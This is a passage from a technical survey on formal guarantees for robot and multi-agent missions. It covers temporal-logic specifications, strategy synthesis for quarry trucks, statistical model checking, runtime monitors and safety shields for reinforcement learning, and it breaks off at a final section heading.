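Khan used Verus, a proof tool for Rust programs, to prove that problems can't occur. Verus confirmed 274 statements, which together establish that his programs detect the four problems correctly and that different ways of managing the shared memory prevent them. These proofs avoid the state explosion because they don't list states, but someone has to design the statements. The proofs also assume that a language model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is usually false in practice. When that assumption fails, the detectors can miss some conflicts.

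Khan measured the overhead of two ways to prevent stale generation. The first lets agents work freely, checks at the end whether anything they read has changed, and makes them start again if it has. In one type of task, this used about 8 per cent more tokens. The second locks data while an agent uses it, which cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan also reproduced a related bug in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application, in which one agent's update silently overwrote another's. He proved that changing how the application stores updates prevents the bug.

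## Case studies of guarantees for whole missions

A warehouse manager wants a team of robots to deliver every order, never block an exit, and return to a charger before their batteries run out. A mission guarantee is a proof that the team will do all of this if stated assumptions hold. Proofs about single components establish much less. Engineers can prove that a lock keeps two robots from entering the same narrow aisle at once, and that a neural network recognises a pallet in slightly altered images, but the team could still leave every order undelivered.

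In temporal logic, the manager's request has three parts:

- for every order k: G (ordered_k → F delivered_k)
- G ¬exit_blocked
- for every robot i: G ¬(empty_i ∧ ¬at_charger_i)

Robots that never leave their chargers satisfy the last two formulas, so the difficulty lies in satisfying all three together.

### From a request to a proof

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have built tools for much of the work of getting from such a request to a proof. Their main case, provided by Volvo Construction Equipment, is a quarry where driverless trucks carry stone from a pile to a primary crusher and then to a secondary one. *Synthesis and Verification of Mission Plans for Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Gu, Baranov and colleagues, 2024) presents the toolset, called MALTA. The table shows how software and people divide the work in the quarry studies.

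| Link in the chain | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal formula | Fills in prepared templates | Decide what the request means and write any formula that has no template |
| Finite model | Divides the map into a grid, finds paths and generates the automata | Mark obstacles, place the tasks, and enter their order and their shortest and longest durations |
| Plan or strategy | Searches the model | Set the time limit, and simplify the mission if the search fails |
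| Low-level controllers | Simulates or checks a separate model of the vehicles' motion | Design the controllers and model the vehicles |
| Assumptions about the environment | Uses the ones in the model | Find, state and test them |

The formula needs more care than its length suggests. Somebody has to decide whether a robot that drives past an exit blocks it, and F allows a delivery to arrive next year. An example in *Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents* (Gu, Enoiu and colleagues) shows how a formula can miss its purpose. It is meant to check that a truck always finishes its tasks within a time limit:

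AG (all tasks finished → clock ≤ limit)

A truck that never finishes anything satisfies this formula, because the condition before the arrow never becomes true. A model checker would correctly report that the property holds. The group's later work also checks AF (all tasks finished ∧ clock ≤ limit), which such a truck violates.

The finite model consists of timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. Each truck has one automaton for its movements and another for its tasks. For example, a truck may start to unload at a primary crusher only if it has loaded stone, it is at the crusher, and no other truck is using that crusher. MALTA generates these automata from the user's entries. Those entries must be based on measurements, because a proof based on a loading time of at most 60 seconds doesn't cover a loader that takes 70.

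*Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, 2020) separates planning from movement to handle the low-level controllers. It checks the planning layer by exhaustively searching timed automata. It models the movement layer with hybrid automata, which include continuously changing quantities such as speed, and checks it with statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs. A guarantee for the whole mission that relies on both layers is therefore partly statistical.

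### Constructing a strategy from a specification

In ordinary model checking, someone has already written the driving rules. Synthesis constructs them from the specification, as a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. For a single controller that sees everything, an algorithm can always construct a strategy from an LTL formula or establish that none exists. In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner proved that any such algorithm takes at least doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case.

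The first exponential increase comes from turning the formula into an automaton, as in model checking. This automaton may be nondeterministic, with several possible transitions for the same input, some of which are right only if certain events follow. For the delivery requirement, one transition can assume that the robot will never put down the package it has just picked up, because the checker only needs to find one execution where that assumption holds. A robot has to choose its next action before later events happen, so the synthesis algorithm needs a deterministic automaton. Converting the nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one can cause a second exponential increase.

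Designers can avoid this cost if they write the specification in a restricted form called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Leaving out the conditions on the starting state, it looks like this:

(G e ∧ GF a₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF aₘ) → (G s ∧ GF g₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF gₙ)

Here e and s are rules about single steps of the environment and the system. GF means "again and again, forever", so each aᵢ is something the environment must keep doing and each gⱼ is something the system must keep achieving. In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed that synthesis from formulas of this form takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of states.

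The manager's request fits the form. The rules about exits and batteries go into s. The designer adds a yes-or-no variable, "pending", for each order, which becomes true when the order arrives and false on delivery. The goal GF ¬pending ensures that no order waits forever. A useful assumption is GF aisle_clear, which means that a forklift driven by a person may enter the aisle but always leaves it. Without that assumption, a driver could prevent every delivery by parking there permanently.

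The algorithm works backwards from each goal. It collects the states from which the robots can reach that goal whatever the environment does, and the states where they can safely wait because they would wait forever only if an assumption failed. It then removes any state from which the robots couldn't go on to the next goal, and repeats until nothing changes. Under the resulting strategy, the robots pursue the goals in turn, so the only information they need besides the current state is which goal comes next.

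Because the formula is an implication, robots can satisfy it by making its assumption false. If a robot parks behind the forklift and traps it in the aisle, the aisle never clears, so the assumption is false and the formula is true even though the robots deliver nothing. A designer therefore has to choose assumptions about the environment that the robots can't make false.

GR(1) synthesis avoids taking time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but it doesn't reduce the number of states. Five warehouse robots can still have up to 10^15 joint states, and the running time is polynomial in that number. The algorithm also requires the controller to observe every variable. If some are hidden, the designer first has to replace states with belief supports (the sets of states the system might be in), and their number may be exponential in the number of states.

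### Planning for trucks in a quarry

TAMAA, the task planner inside MALTA, uses the model checker UPPAAL to find plans. The property it checks is

EF (all trucks finished ∧ clock ≤ limit)

which means that at least one execution finishes in time. If so, UPPAAL returns such an execution, and this becomes the plan. UPPAAL can also search for the fastest one.

MALTA was fast for a single truck when Gu and colleagues tested it on a mission area of about 1.5 square kilometres. Even with 400,000 points on the map, the complete calculation took less than a minute, and scheduling up to ten tasks almost always took less than 0.3 seconds. With a limit of one hour, however, the search timed out for three trucks with five milestones (places where trucks perform tasks) and for four trucks with only three. In the group's earlier experiment, with six milestones, TAMAA needed more than five hours for four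 trucks and ran out of memory for five trucks.

A TAMAA plan also describes only one execution. Suppose the plan has truck 1 load at the stone pile before truck 2. If truck 2 arrives first because its previous task ended early, the plan doesn't cover the situation. The trucks need a strategy with an instruction for every possible order of events. UPPAAL TIGA, a version of UPPAAL for games, can construct one by treating the mission as a game in which the environment decides how long each task takes.

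TIGA searches the model exhaustively, so it suffers from the same explosion. The researchers therefore developed MCRL, which combines model checking with reinforcement learning, a way of learning from rewards. The version in *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues) works as follows:

1. The tool simulates random runs of the mission, with each task's duration drawn at random between its shortest and longest possible value.
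2. When a run finishes the mission in time, a learning algorithm called Q-learning updates a table that gives a value to each action in each situation. Faster runs produce higher values, and later simulations favour actions with high values.
3. The table becomes a strategy in which the trucks always choose the action with the highest value.
4. The model checker follows this strategy through the original model. It ignores the actions that the strategy rejects but explores everything the environment could do.
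5. If the check fails, the user can repeat the process with more simulated runs.

The experiments had three milestones and three tasks, and ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The MCRL times are for the faster of two implementations.

| Trucks | TIGA | MCRL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 4 | 18 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 5 | 54 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 7.9 minutes |

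A strategy that passes step 4 completes the mission in time for every combination of durations in the model. The random durations in step 1 affect how quickly the tool learns, but the proof doesn't depend on them. MCRL is therefore sound, like the tools that use neural networks to propose proofs about circuits, but it isn't complete. If TIGA finishes without finding a strategy, none exists, whereas MCRL may fail just because it needed more runs. MCRL also can't solve missions that require a time-dependent strategy, because its table contains no clocks.

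MCRL does badly when there are many tasks. With two trucks and ten milestones, TIGA took 3.9 seconds and MCRL 34 minutes, and fewer than one in ten of MCRL's attempts produced a strategy that covered every case. MCRL learns only from successful runs, and random driving rarely completes ten tasks in the right order. Gu and colleagues expected penalties for failed runs to help but had not yet tested this.

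MCRL also does not remove the exponential growth. The first paper on the method reported that computing time rose almost linearly from two trucks to six, and suggested that the method could handle more trucks. In the later measurements, however, adding a sixth truck multiplied the time by 12. If each further truck did the same, eight trucks would take about 19 hours. The strategy removes the trucks' choices from the search, but the trucks can still finish their tasks in many orders, which probably accounts for much of the remaining growth.

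These times also depend on several simplifications. Every truck knows which tasks all the others have completed, which avoids the hard problems that arise when teammates have different information. A separate system avoids moving obstacles, and the planner assumes it works. In the example model, the drive between two milestones always takes exactly the same time. If a truck stops for a pedestrian, it arrives later than the model allows, and the proof no longer covers the rest of the mission, even though the truck behaved correctly.

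### A mission with a hidden position

When a robot can't see where it is, a planner can apply the same reasoning to belief supports. For example, in the four-cell corridor from the earlier section, the robot again starts in cell 2 or 3 without knowing which, and must unload in cell 3. This time it must also return to a charger in cell 1 before its battery runs out. Each command to move uses one unit of charge.

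If the wheels can slip any number of times, no battery is large enough to guarantee the mission. The designer therefore assumes at most one slip per delivery, and the planner tracks the robot's cell and how many more times the wheels may slip. In the table, (3, 1) means the robot is in cell 3 and the wheels may still slip once.

| What the robot has observed | Belief support | Next action |
|---|---|---|
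| Nothing but the aisle at the start | (2, 1), (3, 1) | Drive right |
| The aisle after one move | (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) | Drive right |
| The aisle after two moves | (3, 0) | Unload |
| The right end after one move | (4, 1) | Drive left until it sees the aisle, then unload |
| The right end after two moves | (4, 0), (4, 1) | Drive left until it sees the aisle, then unload |

After unloading, the robot drives left until it reaches the charger. In the third row it knows it is in cell 3, because only a robot that started in cell 2 and has slipped once could still see the aisle. In the worst case, the robot starts in cell 2, drives right twice, left once to the unloading point and left twice more to the charger, and slips once on the way back. This takes six units of charge, so a six-unit battery guarantees the mission. With five units, the same strategy can leave the robot stranded in cell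 2.

The number of belief supports grows too fast for a planner to examine all of them in a large building. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018) developed a method for missions in which a robot must reach a goal safely. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the method searches only a part of the belief space defined by the goal, and resembles bounded model checking. Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017) used random sampling to plan over beliefs for cars at junctions without traffic lights. This made larger problems manageable but gave no formal guarantee of correctness.

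### Proving what an agent decides

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that nobody can prove with certainty what a robot will bring about in the real world, so they propose proving properties of its decisions instead. In their systems, a control system handles continuous movement and a "rational agent" makes the larger choices. The agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so a model checker can examine its reasons for acting.

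Ordinary verification of a safety property checks G ¬bad. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

G B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes that". The agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening, and so must never deliberately choose an action that it believes to be unsafe.

This check needs no detailed model of the world. The researchers list the kinds of information the agent's sensors can give it, and the model checker explores every combination. The search can still be large, since 20 yes-or-no signals have about a million combinations at each moment. But it leaves out the physics, and it can examine a team's agents one at a time before a separate logical argument combines the results. The checker can also run on the agent's actual program, although this is much slower than checking a model. The result is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the program would make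 the same decisions as a trained human operator with the same information.

In a search-and-rescue example, a robot looks for survivors on a grid of squares in a collapsed building. Its program tells it to mark a square as empty and move on if it has no belief that a person is there. Once it has marked every square, it believes that the whole area is empty. If its sensor misses a buried survivor, this belief will be false and the robot may abandon the search. Each decision was reasonable given what the robot believed, so a proof about its decisions remains valid even though the mission has failed.

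The same can happen in the corridor. Suppose the wheels slip twice in cell 2. The robot sees the aisle after two moves, concludes that it is in cell 3, unloads, and blocks the fire door. It never chose to unload where it believed there was a fire door. To get from G B ¬bad to G ¬bad, someone must also show that ¬bad is true whenever the agent believes it. That requires evidence about wheels, cameras and floors, which no analysis of the agent's program can provide.

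Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects. Their approach makes the missing evidence easy to identify. In a single large model of the robot and its surroundings, by contrast, an assumption about wheel slip may be buried in code that the people relying on the proof never see.

### What published guarantees rest on

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied assumptions in research on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. From 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, they extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They describe the connection between a proof and the real system with this formula:

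(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". A proof shows that the model m, with design data x such as a training set, satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ. The assumption A relates the model and data to the real system w and its environment e. The symbol u stands for m, x, w and e together. If A is true, the real system has the corresponding property G. In the corridor, Ĝ is the result about the six-unit battery, and A includes the claim that the wheels slip at most once. If they slip twice, the proof is still correct for the model but guarantees nothing about the robot.

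Li and colleagues gave each assumption one or more labels. The labels fall into four groups.

| What the assumption concerns | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, such as its structure and accuracy | 53.8% |
| External conditions, such as other agents, faults and simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical conditions, such as starting states, timing and motors | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

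Li and colleagues conclude that many papers silently assume accurate sensors, even where safety depends on them, so the low share for sensing and perception doesn't mean that sensors rarely matter. One paper in their collection makes its assumption explicit. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most *k* of any *m* successive measurements go missing, which an engineer can test by counting missing readings. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare, although many of these systems contain such networks.

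Many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. A proof that a robot always gets back to its charger may require it to start with a full battery, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that someone switches on halfway through a shift with a partly drained battery. In the study, 27 per cent of the labels for guarantees were for safety, and 4 per cent were for resilience, which includes recovery from faults. There was no separate label for completing a mission.

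These percentages measure how often papers state an assumption, and a single unstated one can invalidate a proof. The labels also involve judgement, and the researchers double-checked only a sample of 10 to 20 per cent for consistency. The survey left out research on security, real-time scheduling and interaction with people, all of which would matter in a warehouse.

### Where automated methods exist and where they don't

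Automated techniques can provide guarantees for missions in which one robot has a known map and a list of tasks. MALTA, for example, plans these missions in seconds, and people mainly have to describe the site and the tasks.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes another mission of this kind, for an inspection robot in a nuclear storage facility. The robot has to visit four points in a fixed order, measure radiation at each, and stay out of forbidden zones. It slows down if the radiation exceeds one threshold, and stops and waits for people to retrieve it if the radiation exceeds a higher one. It ends the mission early if its battery runs low. The researchers check the robot's logic with one model checker, FDR4, and calculate the probabilities of different outcomes with another, PRISM. When the PRISM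 results change, software automatically updates the assurance case, a structured argument that links safety claims to their evidence. People still have to link the FDR4 results to the assurance case by hand.

The inspection robot's specification, "complete the route or stop safely", is easier to satisfy than the warehouse manager's request because it allows the robot to stop before finishing. This specification can hold even in a building where nobody could guarantee that the robot completes the route. Many real missions could use a requirement of this form, as long as a stopped robot isn't itself a hazard, as it might be if it stopped in front of an exit in the warehouse.

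Automated methods also exist for small teams that share all their information. MCRL produced verified strategies for up to six trucks, but with only three tasks. The quarry results all come from one research group and variations on one site, so they don't show how far other methods could scale. A designer might verify a larger fleet by dividing it among separate halls and checking each hall under assumptions about the others, if robots in different halls rarely affect one another.

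For many other missions, the complaint that formal verification scales poorly is justified. None of these case studies provides an automatic proof that covers the plan, the vehicles' motion, the cameras and the people nearby. Gu and colleagues think a fully automated solution that handles every variation efficiently is infeasible, even within the quarry. Their tool lets engineers adapt the generated models by hand, but the engineers need to understand timed automata.

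The gap is largest for teams whose members have different information and can't always communicate. The quarry tools avoid this problem by assuming that every truck knows the status of every task. Without that assumption, the synthesis problem is undecidable, so faster computers won't produce a general method. A designer can make the problem decidable by imposing a restriction, such as a hierarchy of information, but the real warehouse then has to meet it.

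## Experiments with sampling, runtime monitors and shields

A simulator stores only the current state of the warehouse, so it can run five robots even though they have up to 10^15 joint states. Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate how often a system fails. A runtime monitor checks the current execution, and a shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation. All three work even if the controller is a neural network that no tool can analyse, but each gives a weaker guarantee than a full search.

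### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Suppose the robots have to get through a shift of 1,000 steps without a collision. The tool simulates *n* independent shifts and calculates the share p̂ of them that succeed. If the true probability of success is p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by e or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

To keep this chance at or below d, set the right-hand side equal to d and solve for n:

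n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, just as the sample size of an opinion poll doesn't depend on the country's population. At a million steps a second, the simulations take about 18 seconds, while listing the states of five robots would take 32 years.

| Error | Confidence | Runs |
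|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9999% | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

In statistical model checking, raising the confidence in an estimate takes relatively few extra runs, but making its margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Some chance of a wrong answer remains however many runs there are, so the method cannot prove that a failure is impossible.

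This matters most when failures are rare. If the true probability of failure is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)^n. Concluding with 95 per cent confidence that q is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, because a system with q equal to one in a million would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many. If one run fails, the same conclusion takes about 4.7 million runs. The simulator can do 3 million shifts in under an hour, but real robots that needed ten minutes per shift would take 57 years. Some techniques make failures more frequent in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. They can save many runs, but usually only if someone already has a good idea of how the failures happen.

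The simulator also has to stop each run at some point. A robot that hasn't delivered its package after 1,000 steps may still do so later, so a requirement such as F delivered needs a deadline before a run can count as a failure.

### Choices without probabilities

The formula assumes that the model gives a probability for every possible outcome. In *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) distinguish such stochastic models from non-deterministic ones, which list the possible outcomes without their probabilities. A model of a forklift driven by a person is usually non-deterministic, since nobody knows the probability that the driver will turn left.

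A simulator needs a rule for choosing turns, so its user might let the forklift turn left or right with equal probability. Suppose the forklift passes 20 junctions and only one of the 2^20 possible routes, about a million, leads to a collision. In 18,445 runs, the simulator has a 98 per cent chance of never taking that route. It would then estimate the probability of a collision at zero, even though a driver who took that route on every shift would collide each time.

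The estimate is correct for a driver who turns at random. A guarantee against every driver requires finding the driver's worst strategy, which is the kind of search that sampling was meant to avoid. Simulation can find a bad strategy, which is a real counterexample in the model, but it can't rule out bad strategies among those it didn't try. MCRL, the planner for the quarry trucks, therefore needed a model checker to confirm the strategies it had learned from random runs.

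Hidden information causes no such difficulty if the controllers are fixed. The simulator has access to the full state and passes each robot only what its sensors would detect, so simulating five poorly informed robots takes about as much computation as simulating five well-informed ones.

### What a monitor can conclude in finite time

A runtime monitor turns the specification into an automaton and updates it after each step of the real system. It doesn't need a list of the system's states. To check that a robot never visits all ten shelves of hazardous goods, the monitor needs to store only ten yes-or-no values, one per shelf.

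A runtime monitor observes only a finite part of an execution, so it can report a violation only if no continuation could satisfy the specification, and success only if every continuation would.

| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is never empty away from the charger | G ¬(empty ∧ ¬at_charger) | Yes | No |
| The robot eventually reaches the shelf | F at_shelf | No | Yes |
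| The robot reaches the shelf and has no collision before then | ¬collision U at_shelf | Yes | Yes |
| The robot always puts down its package eventually | G (loaded → F ¬loaded) | No | No |
| The robot always puts down its package within ten minutes | G (loaded → F_[0,10] ¬loaded) | Yes | No |

The second formula belongs to co-safe LTL. Yin and colleagues explain that every infinite execution that satisfies a co-safe formula has a finite beginning that is enough to show the formula holds. A monitor for the fourth formula would never reach a conclusion. No finite run can prove the formula, because a robot that has always put down its packages might keep the next one forever, and no finite run can refute it, because it is a liveness property. The last formula uses metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. The deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property,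 which a monitor can refute.

A runtime monitor checks only the executions that happen, so a year without an alarm shows only that the year was free of violations. It also detects a violation only when it occurs, which is still useful for a late package but too late to prevent a collision. Some monitors for language-model agents therefore check each action before the agent carries it out.

### When the monitor sees only part of the state

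A monitor with incomplete sensors has to work with belief supports, as a robot does. In the four-cell corridor, cells 2 and 3 look alike, and unloading in cell 2 blocks a fire door. The robot starts in one of these two cells, and the monitor receives the robot's observations and actions.

| Observations before the robot unloads | Possible cells | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the aisle, with no moves | 2 or 3 | None |
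| The right end, then the aisle after a move left | 3 | No violation |
| The left end, then the aisle after a move right | 2 | Violation |

The monitor can report a violation only if every state in the support is a violation, and can rule one out only if none is. In the first row, a cautious designer might have the monitor raise an alarm anyway and accept some false alarms.

A monitor has to track only the support that occurs, while a planning algorithm has to consider all the supports that might arise. The 1,000-state robot with 50 observations has up to 52 million possible supports, but the monitor needs just one list of at most 20 states at any moment. With five robots, each of which could be in any of 20 states, that list may contain 20^5, or 3.2 million, joint states. The monitor also needs a model of how the robots move. Without one, it can't determine that a robot which drove left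 from the right end must be in cell 3.

### Computing which actions are safe

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to use a shield with an agent that learns from rewards. In pre-shielding, the agent can choose only from a list of safe actions. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, the shield operates during learning, when the agent tries many actions at random.

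The three-cell corridor, with the charger in cell 0 and the shelf in cell 2, can illustrate how a designer builds a shield. The robot has a battery of five units. At every step it either moves to a neighbouring cell, which uses one unit, or refills at the charger. There are 18 states of the form (cell, charge).

1. Mark the states that violate the specification, (1, 0) and (2, 0).
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. From (2, 1) the robot can only drive to (1, 0), so (2, 1) is doomed too.
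3. Repeat step 2 until it finds no new states. Here it finds none, and 15 states remain unmarked.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that always lead to another unmarked state.

The shield blocks moving right in (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). In (1, 2), the move would lead to (2, 1), where the battery still has charge, but the robot could not get back from there. A rule that checked only the next state would have allowed this move.

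Every execution under the shield satisfies the safety property, whatever the agent has learned. The shield does not guarantee liveness, because a robot that never goes to the shelf also satisfies that property.

With a shield, the designer doesn't have to analyse the agent, but someone still has to model the robots' surroundings, and the algorithm has to classify every state of that model as marked or unmarked. For five robots that again means up to 10^15 states. The calculation is the same as checking the ATL formula ⟨⟨robots⟩⟩ G safe with full information, so it has the same complexity.

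### Shields for one agent with partial information

When the agent can't see the full state, the shield applies the same steps to belief supports. It allows an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever support results. In the corridor with the fire door, it would block unloading as long as the robot might be in cell 2.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six grid tasks, such as crossing a grid without running out of fuel and reaching an exit without meeting a faster robot. The models had 37 to 5,976 states, and computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds. The table shows the number of violations in 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, for agents that used the learning algorithm REINFORCE. An episode can have at most one violation.

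| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the software works. More surprisingly, agents that lost their shield gradually (last row) had learned to avoid most dangers without it, although they no longer had a safety guarantee.

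Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input helped it learn faster but didn't make it safe. An agent that also received the shield's list of safe actions but was free to ignore it still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations.

Shields also helped agents complete some tasks. On the obstacle grid, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one. In the task with the faster robot, however, a shielded agent moving at random reached the exit only 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent without a shield. In the refuelling task with very short episodes, agents without a shield did better. They risked running out of fuel but often didn't, while the shielded agents turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

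Carr and colleagues prove that an agent will eventually reach its goal if the shield also blocks dead ends and the agent keeps trying every allowed action. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

### Splitting one shield between two agents

With several agents, a central shield has to approve their joint action, so they must communicate at every step. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell. Both may wait, or either one may enter, but they must not enter together. If each robot has its own shield and they can't communicate, every combination of individually allowed actions has to be safe. One robot may then enter or wait, but the other must always wait in that situation, so the robots lose one of the three safe joint actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requirement generally makes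 separate shields stricter than the central shield they come from.

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis measured how much stricter separate shields for each agent are than one central shield. Their algorithm starts with one safe joint action in each state and adds individual actions as long as every combination stays safe. In a task where two agents must swap places in a maze without colliding, the central shield allowed 23.3 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the separate shields allowed 22.1. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

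The table gives average rewards for some of the tasks, with violations per 100 test episodes in brackets. There were no violations with either kind of shield. In the last task, the agents have momentum but see only their relative positions.

| Task | Central shield | Separate shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR maze, fixed start | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 (12.3) |
| Pentagon maze, fixed start | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 (4.8) |
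| MIT maze, fixed start | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 (0) |
| Momentum, random start | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 (115.7) |

The unshielded agents also had no violations in the MIT maze, but the evidence for their safety comes from testing, whereas the shielded agents' result follows from a proof about the model. For an unshielded agent, 100 test episodes without a violation show only that its failure rate is below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

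The shield for the mazes had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the one for agents with momentum had 170,348. Both covered only two agents and ignored walls and rewards. Melcer and colleagues note that the size of a central shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, so splitting it afterwards doesn't avoid that growth.

### Agents that observe different things

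The 2022 method requires both agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. Without it, the problem is undecidable in general, for the same reasons as distributed synthesis. The paper's algorithm always stops, but it may report failure even when a suitable pair of shields exists.

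The main difficulty is deciding which agent must adapt to the other. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, and only agent A can tell the two states apart. Fixing B's action works because A can adapt to it in each state, but B can't adapt if A's action is fixed. An algorithm that decides separately for each state may fix the wrong agent's action. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states, so the researchers translate the whole choice into a SAT formula and use a solver to find a consistent combination.

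The hardest test puts two agents on a grid where each sees only the neighbouring squares and has to move at every step. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals the other agent for one step if it is within five squares, and then needs to recharge. The SAT method found shields for this task, which earlier methods could not do. The table shows average rewards, again with violations per 100 episodes in brackets.

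| Grid and recharge time | Separate shields, no memory | Separate shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

On the small grid, keeping the agents safe without communication greatly reduced their reward, especially when the flashlight took a long time to recharge. One step of memory recovered much of the loss, because an agent that has just seen the other one can move safely for a short while. On the larger grid, shields with memory gave the best average reward, but the results for the central shield and for no shield varied so much between training runs that the ranking is uncertain.

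### Local shields for larger teams

Shielding can cover more agents by dividing the floor instead of the team. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a factored shield, in which each region has its own shield and a robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides approve. Otherwise it stays where it is. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) reports that robots get stuck at the borders because neither shield has the other's information, so they reject moves that are safe. Its method lets the shields of nearby robots merge instead. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), those merged shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't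 guarantee safety indefinitely.

Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent from the few variables it observes, and connect the shields using assume-guarantee reasoning. Their main example is a line of cars that must each keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the car in front. No shield exists for a middle car on its own, because it can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can't keep its distance. So they start with the last car, whose shield guarantees that it never hits the car ahead. The next car's shield assumes this guarantee and provides one of its own, and so on up the line. Each car relies only on the cars behind it, so the assumptions are never circular.

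| Cars | Maximum distance | One central shield | One shield per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 metres | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 200 metres | Less than 3% complete after 12 hours | 6.5 seconds |
| 10 | 200 metres | Out of reach | 6.5 seconds |

The time doesn't increase when the number of cars goes from three to ten, because every car can use a copy of the same shield. A second example, a chemical plant with ten connected tanks, needed only two types of shield, which took less than a second to compute.

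The shields also made learning easier. Because each car's behaviour depends on few others, the researchers could train the agents one after another. In the ten-car line, this reduced the average penalty, which measures the gaps between cars, from 71,871 for shielded cars acting at random to 26,435. The best result for MAPPO, a standard learning method without a shield, was 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashes. In the plant, the shielded agents trained one at a time had a penalty of 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO agents.

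These are the clearest gains from shields in a larger team, and they depend on structure that many teams lack. Cars in a line affect only their neighbours, and stone, packages or chemicals often flow in one direction. Warehouse robots crossing the same open floor can each endanger any other, so they can't be put in an order where each robot relies only on earlier ones. People also have to supply the guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". The contract-based method of 2026 partly addresses this problem by letting the agents learn which of several contracts, all proved safe in advance, gives the best rewards. Among other recent work, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) and *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extend the approach to hidden information.

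### Where the shield's model comes from

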